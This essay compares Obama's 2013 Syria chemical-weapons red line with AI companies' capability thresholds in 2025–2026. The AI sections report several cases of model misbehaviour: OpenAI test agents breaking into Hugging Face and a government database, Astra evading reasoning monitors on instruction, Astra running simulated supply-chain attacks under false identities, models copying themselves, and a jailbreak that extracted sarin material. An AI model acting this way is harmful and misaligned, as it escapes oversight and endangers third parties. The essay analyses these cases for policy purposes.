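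US warships began moving towards Syria two days later. In a briefing preserved by Syrian Memory, White House spokesman Josh Earnest reminded reporters that the administration had repeatedly promised to hold the regime accountable if it used these weapons. According to Eoyang and Peritz, the most likely plan was to fire Tomahawk missiles from ships at military targets, but not at the chemical stores. Hitting the stores might have spread the chemicals or left them for anyone to take. Such an attack would have punished Assad for using chemical weapons but left most of his arsenal in place.

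Obama then lost support for a strike. On 29 August the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion backing military action in principle, which ruled out British participation. By the next day, 140 members of Congress, 21 of them fellow Democrats, had signed a letter telling Obama that a strike without congressional authorisation would violate the constitutional separation of powers. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. A Senate committee approved the request by 10 votes to 7. The House of Representatives looked likely to reject it, and neither chamber held a full vote.

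In early September the Pew Research Center found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed air strikes and 29 per cent favoured them. The public seems to have cared more about staying out of another war than about whether the president kept his word, which fits Snyder and Borghard's account of audience costs better than Fearon's.

### "The world set a red line"

On 4 September, with the vote in Congress still ahead, a reporter in Stockholm asked Obama whether he needed a strike to preserve his credibility. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he replied. He argued that governments representing 98 per cent of the world's people had adopted a treaty against chemical weapons, and that Congress had endorsed the line by ratifying that treaty and passing the Syria Accountability Act of 2003. He said the credibility at stake was that of Congress and the international community, not his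 own.

Part of this is right. In 1968 Syria itself had accepted the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons. Amy Smithson, a specialist in chemical weapons, told Farley that the ban counts as customary international law, which binds even states outside the treaty. Obama could also fairly say that he hadn't made up the line. A threat is easier to understand and justify when it is attached to a widely accepted ban than to a limit a president has invented.

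But as Farley points out, neither the Convention nor the 2003 act authorised anyone to use force. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, and Russia and China had repeatedly blocked action against Assad at the United Nations. The act provides for economic sanctions. The threat of "enormous consequences" came from Obama alone. He had said "for us" and "my calculus", and in April one of his officials had told reporters that the president was "the one who laid down that marker".

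Obama's red line and the Convention's ban covered the same act, but they were different commitments made by different people. Governments that joined the Convention promised not to use chemical weapons, without promising to bomb a government that did. By treating the two as one, Obama used the treaty's legitimacy to support a strike that the treaty doesn't provide for, and he spread the blame for any failure to strike to people who had never threatened one. Merging them is also dangerous in practice, because if each country had the right to enforce a near-universal ban militarily, any government could attack another based on its own intelligence about a chemical attack.

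### The Russian offer and the disarmament

On 9 September a reporter in London asked the US secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Kerry's department called the remark rhetorical, but within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly urged Syria to put the weapons under international control, and his Syrian counterpart welcomed the proposal. Obama and Vladimir Putin had already discussed the idea at a summit in St Petersburg a few days before. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

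Kerry and Lavrov agreed a framework in Geneva on 14 September. Syria would list its chemical weapons within a week, admit inspectors by November, and be rid of everything by mid-2014. Syria acceded to the Convention that day. On 27 September the Executive Council of the OPCW, the Convention's inspectorate, set out the details. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 the same day (UN News, *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*, 2026).

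Resolution 2118 made the US-Russian deal legally binding on Syria. In it, the Security Council also warned that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But the Council would have to vote on those measures separately, so Russia could still veto them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

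The disarmament went faster than many specialists had expected, despite the war in Syria. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients for nerve agents rather than finished weapons. The last shipment left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest by January 2016. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

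Assad gave up his chemical weapons to avoid American air strikes and under pressure from Russia and the United States, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The threat of strikes had not stopped him from using sarin, but it was credible enough to make him surrender most of his stockpile, despite Congress's reluctance.

### Chlorine, sarin and missile strikes

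In April 2014, while ships were still removing the declared chemicals, government helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine was the obvious way to get around the Geneva framework, which had not taken away Syria's supply, and each attack killed few people compared with Ghouta. Obama acknowledged in May 2015 that using chlorine like this could count as prohibited, but he added that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, and he ordered no strike.

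In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a paper from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 336 chemical attacks during the war. They attribute about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group, and say roughly nine in ten came after the Ghouta attack. The UN and the OPCW, which required stronger proof, confirmed far fewer. Their Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

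Donald Trump, who had urged Obama not to attack in 2013, responded to Khan Shaykhun within three days. US ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which the Americans said the plane had taken off. A year later, on 7 April 2018, an attack on Douma, a town in Ghouta, killed 43 people. A week after that attack, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. OPCW investigators concluded only later that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma.

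The first strike did not end the attacks. Planes were flying from Shayrat again within about a day, and OPCW investigators found that the air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. After the second strike, the United States accused Assad's forces of only one more chemical attack, with chlorine, in May 2019, and did not strike. However, by the summer of 2018 the government had retaken the suburbs around Damascus and was winning the war, so it had less use for gas. The missiles may have helped reduce the attacks, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the government's victories.

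The Security Council had authorised neither strike. Britain justified its part in the 2018 strike as humanitarian intervention, a doctrine that many states reject. After Khan Shaykhun, Trump said that Syria had violated the Convention. Like Obama in Stockholm, he cited the treaty as a reason for military action, which it does not authorise.

### The Convention's own penalty

After Russia's veto, the Convention's members gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers itself. Its new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine in the other, which hit a hospital.

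*The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that if Syria had sarin to drop in 2017, its 2013 declaration could not have been complete, so an attack was also proof of a hidden stock. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare every chemical weapon it still had, and settle the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

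In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. Newsday (2026) reported that no member had received this sanction before. The vote came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah and seven years after the first use of chlorine.

Losing its right to vote in The Hague was a slight punishment for gassing towns. Syria still belonged to the Convention, could attend meetings and kept all its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors. Unlike Obama's threat, the process included a published finding by investigators who did not answer to the government deciding whether to go to war. Russia still rejected their findings, and Syria denied all the allegations.

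### Since Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors inspect properly for the first time. Assad's officials had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of the suspected sites and collected documents and samples. Some of the samples showed traces of chemical warfare agents.

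That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

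On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had drafted the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it. Syria had not met the condition, set in 2021, that it complete every measure demanded in 2020, and 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about its declaration were still open. In November 2025 the members had allowed the Council to restore the rights anyway by taking account of "any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) also specified that the decision created no precedent.

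There was good reason not to apply the condition strictly, because the penalized government no longer existed and its successor was opening the sites. But Syria is still legally the same member with the same obligations, and Abdulghany stresses that the decision does not certify the declaration as complete or affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

Destruction has begun on a small scale. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014, Nakamitsu reported at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). At the same meeting the Syrian ambassador said his country was preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons, and complained that Israeli attacks had disrupted the inspectors' visits. On 23 November a Syrian minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced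 the destruction of a first chemical missile, Shatta reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

### Two verdicts on the red line

People who judge the episode a failure usually mean that the United States lost credibility. Two of Obama's defence secretaries, Panetta and Chuck Hagel, have said so. France had aircraft ready when Obama turned to Congress, and French officials were dismayed. Critics also connect Syria to Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine six months later. In April 2017 Trump's White House blamed the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun on Obama, saying he had set a red line and then done "nothing".

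Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so the claim that nothing followed is plainly wrong. The argument that Obama's decision not to strike Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea rests mostly on timing. In Jeffrey Goldberg's *The Obama Doctrine* (2016), Obama answers that Putin had sent troops into Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and had more than 100,000 soldiers in Iraq. Bush had clearly shown that he was willing to use force. Ukraine also mattered far more to Russia than to the United States, and no American president had promised to fight for it.

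Political scientists disagree about whether backing down harms a state's credibility in later crises. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how leaders assessed their opponents' threats in the 1930s and during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials did not take his next threat less seriously. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to the opponent's past conduct.

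Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached the opposite result in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using statistics on many disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They object that Press studied crises already under way, when a reputation for weakness might already have encouraged an adversary to start the crisis. They also argue that leaders judge an opponent's interests partly by its past conduct, so the two can't be treated as separate.

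Both findings could apply to Syria. The easiest lesson for foreign leaders to draw in 2013 was that Americans did not want to fight in Syria, which is weak evidence about what Americans would do for a treaty ally. However, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found effects beyond the original setting, so some wider harm is possible. It is also debatable whether Obama backed down in the sense these studies mean, since he called off the strike in return for a larger concession than it was meant to win.

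Assad's behaviour is better evidence than Putin's, but it is mixed. He kept using chlorine, which suggests he had worked out what Obama would tolerate. But no later sarin attack came close to the scale of Ghouta, and investigators did not confirm another use of sarin by his forces until 2017. That could mean he still feared a strike, or that he had much less sarin.

The favourable view of Obama's decision not to strike Syria rests on the removal of its declared chemical arsenal. Obama told Goldberg that he was proud of the decision, and that proving a willingness to bomb someone is a very poor reason to do it. The strongest evidence in his favour is that the planned missile strikes would have avoided the chemical stores. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 each hit a few targets and removed nothing comparable to the declared arsenal.

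The discoveries since 2024 weaken this verdict but do not overturn it. Assad kept enough sarin, or its ingredients, to kill people at Khan Shaykhun, and he hid munitions and whole sites for more than a decade. The OPCW still regards the undeclared quantities as potentially large. Assad had been the target of a strike, but after he joined the Convention, disarmament needed his cooperation, which made him harder to punish while the ships were loading.

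Even so, if the 1,300 tonnes had stayed in Syria, others might have seized them. The Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria in 2014, just as the last declared chemicals were leaving, and Assad's army collapsed within two weeks in 2024. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The first danger Obama named in August 2012, before he mentioned a red line, was weapons "falling into the hands of the wrong people".

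## What followed when AI models crossed thresholds

In April 2013 the White House wanted to "firmly establish" that Syria had used sarin before deciding how to respond. AI companies have tended to act on weaker evidence. When Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger safeguards, in 2025, they could no longer rule out that their models could help someone make a weapon, but they had not shown that the models could do so. Requiring less proof makes sense because a needless filter does much less harm than a mistaken missile strike.

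### The first crossings

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and put its ASL-3 protections into effect the same day. The company's policy still required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

The most informative evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. According to Anthropic's modelling, the risk remained acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times, while an uplift of five times would add significantly to it. The result was below 2.8, but each score had a margin of error of 13 points,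 and Anthropic's leaders decided that it was too close to the limit.

The consequences were modest for most customers. New filters blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and more than 100 security controls made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic announced no delay. The required safeguards were in place, but they did not always work. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, soon reported that a colleague had got past them in six hours and obtained more than 15 pages of material on sarin.

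OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This went further than OpenAI's framework required, since the framework commits the company only to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Before the launch, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found several flaws that let users bypass the filters on many kinds of request, and OpenAI fixed them.

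The rating was still a precaution more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model exceeded the warning level on three of four biological tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. Laboratory trials with human participants might still reverse the rating. Safety training has also made these tests harder to interpret, because models now refuse many of the questions. On one test with a warning level of 80 per cent, the model scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if every refusal counted as a correct answer. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting refusals as correct, so a model can reach a threshold partly by declining to answer.

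In August 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think similarly reached the company's early-warning level for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company released it with extra precautions.

OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026, which led to a dispute about what the company had promised. Its framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' wishes, before large-scale internal use of a model with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and thereby breaking California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI denied this, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The phrase it relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears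 in the framework's column describing the risk, next to the column listing the safeguards.

### Astra and the promise to halt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI restricted what its most advanced models could do inside its research systems and paused some training for two weeks while it improved security. Soon afterwards, its staff tested Astra, a stronger model that was not involved in the break-in.

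OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, a conclusion reached the night before. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

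For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights, but allowed work that met them to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework, although the framework uses the word "halt".

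OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra. Smaller training runs and some evaluations had gone ahead.

Some of this would have happened without the threshold, since OpenAI's September post attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The Critical warning mainly led to tighter security for all work on Astra and automatic monitoring whenever the model used tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the monitors is false. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it checks, which is a substantial amount for a company that needs all the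 chips it can get.

The break-in is awkward for the idea of capability thresholds because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models below OpenAI's Critical level, since Astra was the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied all of its monitoring to its own tests.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends mostly on what "specified" means. The halt ends once the company has set out a Critical standard, even if it has not yet met that standard. If the list of controls in the 7 August notice counts, the halt was over within a day of the finding that triggered it. But on 18 August OpenAI was still working out its security requirements. The closest thing to a published standard is a short passage in the 1 September post, where OpenAI says safeguards must robustly prevent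 attackers from using Astra against well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI had already restarted its large training run on 28 August. It may have had a fuller standard internally by then, but outsiders could not have checked the training against it.

OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt had not yet begun. In August it had only a suspicion, and the framework generally requires extra safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical. This is a fair reading of a document that contains both rules. But under this reading the halt would almost never apply, because a company that prepares safeguards while it is unsure will nearly always have specified some by the time it is sure.

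In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026, it was still promising that update.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

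The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found a way to run commands on a computer through a widely used web browser. The experts then realised this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

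Irregular, an outside security company, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class.

The framework's first definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described full attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so it could have made a reasonable case for rating Astra below Critical. It chose the higher rating, which counts against the suspicion that companies will always interpret results in their own favour. However, the rating could also help OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and a warning about how well a model can hack can also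 advertise it to defenders.

### A release with restrictions

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice and two days after confirming the rating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release the model, and suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended how to proceed, and management decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

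The rating changed what customers received. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, as it had announced (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Approved security teams would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known type of flaw, compared with 92 per cent for Astra with Daybreak Blue access. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model for security teams.

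Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) covered the revision that replaced these limits. The test is now whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra might have passed the old test, which also took safeguards into account. But OpenAI would have had to rate the model's risk with safeguards in place, which the current rule does not require.

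OpenAI did publish a good deal about how well its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for the filters to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra had become harder to monitor. The company had made monitoring a model's written reasoning one of its main protections against the model acting on its own, but Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

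OpenAI had tempted its models to attack the systems surrounding a test instead of doing the assigned task. Sol did so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. On 28 September, however, Britain's AI Security Institute raised further doubts when it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, sometimes by inventing false identities. The attacks affected no real systems.

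Both results can be true, because a model may avoid the kind of misbehaviour its developer trained against and still engage in another kind. OpenAI had added its own warning to the system card on 9 September that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable everywhere.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) independently supported the Critical rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with strong security and no deliberate way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run (12 out of 12 for the successor), while Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the successor's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched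 off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

These conditions make the test a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. They matter less for the rating, which concerns what a model can do without its safeguards. The institute thought its result supported OpenAI's finding, but by then Astra had been on sale for three months, and the institute has no power to order a model off the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their own defences.

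### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The next important threshold Anthropic crossed was for a doubled rate of AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the doubling or expects it. Anthropic said it had met this threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

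Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This suggests that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but it does not prove that Anthropic had crossed it in the observed sense, because well-specified tasks are only part of AI progress. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

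This was a stronger outside check than OpenAI had for Astra before its release, because METR studied Anthropic's records as well as its models. Readers can check much less than METR could, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

The policy then in force required little of Anthropic, which needed an outside review only if the public version of a risk report left out important information. Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay also became relevant once the threshold was crossed, but it probably has neither the clear lead nor the uniformly careful competitors that those promises depend on, so it could meet the threshold and carry on.

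Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to do more. Crossing a very similar threshold required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves from taking the model's weights. The company had promised to hold back if it could not provide that security, whatever its competitors did.

OpenAI measures the same danger differently. In September it placed Astra below its lower level for AI self-improvement, roughly the point where a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Astra had solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, still short of the company's warning level. The two findings do not contradict each other, since one company was judging a model's skill and the other the speed of progress, but a reader who saw only the announcements could easily conclude that Anthropic was far ahead.

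### The "self-replicating red line"

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University claimed in the title of a paper that *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. That line came from the wider discussion among scientists, not from a company. The researchers gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software to act on a computer and told them to copy themselves. In ten trials each, Meta's model produced a separate working copy five times and Alibaba's did so nine times.

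The task in the paper was easier than the alarmed headlines suggested. The models' weights were already on the computer, and nobody was trying to stop the models. An ordinary script can copy files and start a program. The new result was that the models worked out the steps and dealt with obstacles themselves.

It is also debatable whether the Fudan models crossed the line that scientists set in Beijing, which concerns AI systems copying themselves without human approval and assistance. The models had no assistance, but the researchers had told them to copy themselves, which looks like approval.

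In a later study, *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at the UK institute broke self-replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power, acquiring the weights and keeping a copy running. They concluded that no model they tested was yet a credible threat. The best model did well on many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks when buying services and to set up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

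The Beijing statement bound no company, so nobody had to act on the Fudan result. Meta and Alibaba could not have recalled the models anyway, since people had downloaded them. Anthropic had already downgraded autonomous replication in its policy, and in April 2025 OpenAI placed it among the dangers to study further, with the option of making it a full category later.

### Did the thresholds work?

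The companies' thresholds arguably worked as designed. Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly acted before they had proof, strengthening protections before or at release each time. The consequences also became more severe as the models became more dangerous. Neither company announced a delay in 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run, took on the burden of constant monitoring, and denied most customers the functions that made Astra valuable to hackers. A company that regarded its framework as public relations would have had little reason to declare a model Critical on arguable evidence.

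The opposing argument is that companies weakened the consequences as their models approached the thresholds. The clearest evidence is in their written promises. Sixteen months before it released a model rated Critical, OpenAI dropped its fixed limits on the risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause nine months before it met its research threshold. When OpenAI reached the only level at which it had written that it would "halt", it slowed down rather than halting.

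Both descriptions are accurate, because one is mostly about what the companies did and the other about what they promised. They did more in 2026 than in 2025 but committed themselves to less. That is reassuring as long as their leaders want to be careful, but thresholds were supposed to protect against a time when they don't. Anthropic and OpenAI released every model they had rated as crossing a threshold, because each time the company judged its own safeguards good enough. Neither has yet faced the hardest situation, in which it would have to keep a finished model off the market for months because its safeguards had failed, while a rival sold something similar.

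Such a case would be the best evidence, but other evidence could come sooner. OpenAI could publish a dated copy of its Critical standard, which would support the first reading if staff wrote it before they knew which safeguards would be ready, and the second if they assembled it from whatever was available in August. The advice of its Safety Advisory Group would show whether managers had overruled a recommendation to wait. Records of serious misuse that got past the safeguards would show whether they were sufficient in practice. The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is another test, since OpenAI now has a Critical model on sale and a strong commercial reason to make that level less demanding.

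| Crossing | Who made the finding | Promised consequence | Actual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication line from Beijing, December 2024 | University researchers | None | More research; no model withdrawn |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons, May 2025 | Anthropic, unable to rule the ability out | ASL-3 protections | Protections applied at launch; no announced delay |
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical, July 2025 | OpenAI, as a precaution | High-standard security, and misuse safeguards before release | Safeguards applied at launch; no announced delay |
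| OpenAI, High cybersecurity, February 2026 | OpenAI | The same, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Release, followed by a dispute over whether the last requirement applied |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity, August–September 2026 | OpenAI; the UK institute's result supported it in December | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards | Partial pause, new controls, and release after 27 days with some functions restricted |
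| Anthropic, AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Anthropic, after METR's assessment | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only under conditions about competitors | Disclosure in a securities filing; no pause required |

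## Who has the authority to draw a binding line

Each time a company announced in 2025 or 2026 that its model had crossed a capability threshold, that company also decided what to do about it. Outside evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute published findings, but neither could order a developer to stop. Companies, scientists and governments each have some right to make that decision.

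Companies base their claim to authority on their knowledge of the systems. OpenAI rated Astra Critical three months before the British institute published results that supported the rating. Yet the companies' leaders no longer ask to decide alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). A company can also know its model well without knowing how its choices will affect other people. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The American developers had presumably meant those restrictions to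 stop attackers, but they also hindered a victim's defence.

Scientists can claim independence, since they don't lose sales when a regulator stops a model. But that doesn't give them the right to decide for others, and some are wary of trying. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who both signed the Global Call, lead the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When the panel presented its first report in July 2026, they deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel also warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept while the evidence is incomplete, and that is a political question that expertise can't settle.

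Governments can compel a company to obey, and in a democracy voters can remove the government. But only a few governments have much of an AI industry to compel. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. On the day Altman spoke, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australians can vote out their own government, but not the US government, which has the most power over OpenAI.

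### How governments answered the Global Call

The United States answered within two days of the launch, though it did not mention the campaign. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, its representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. He also argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". This argument has some merit, because a world body that could forbid models would itself be very powerful, and authoritarian governments would help to run it.

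This refusal covered central control but not every shared prohibition. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. In June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). But the Global Call's organisers want an independent oversight body as well as prohibitions, and the United States has rejected any such body. The organisers had hoped that countries would endorse a first set of lines at the February 2026 summit in India. On the summit's last day, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios,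 said again that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

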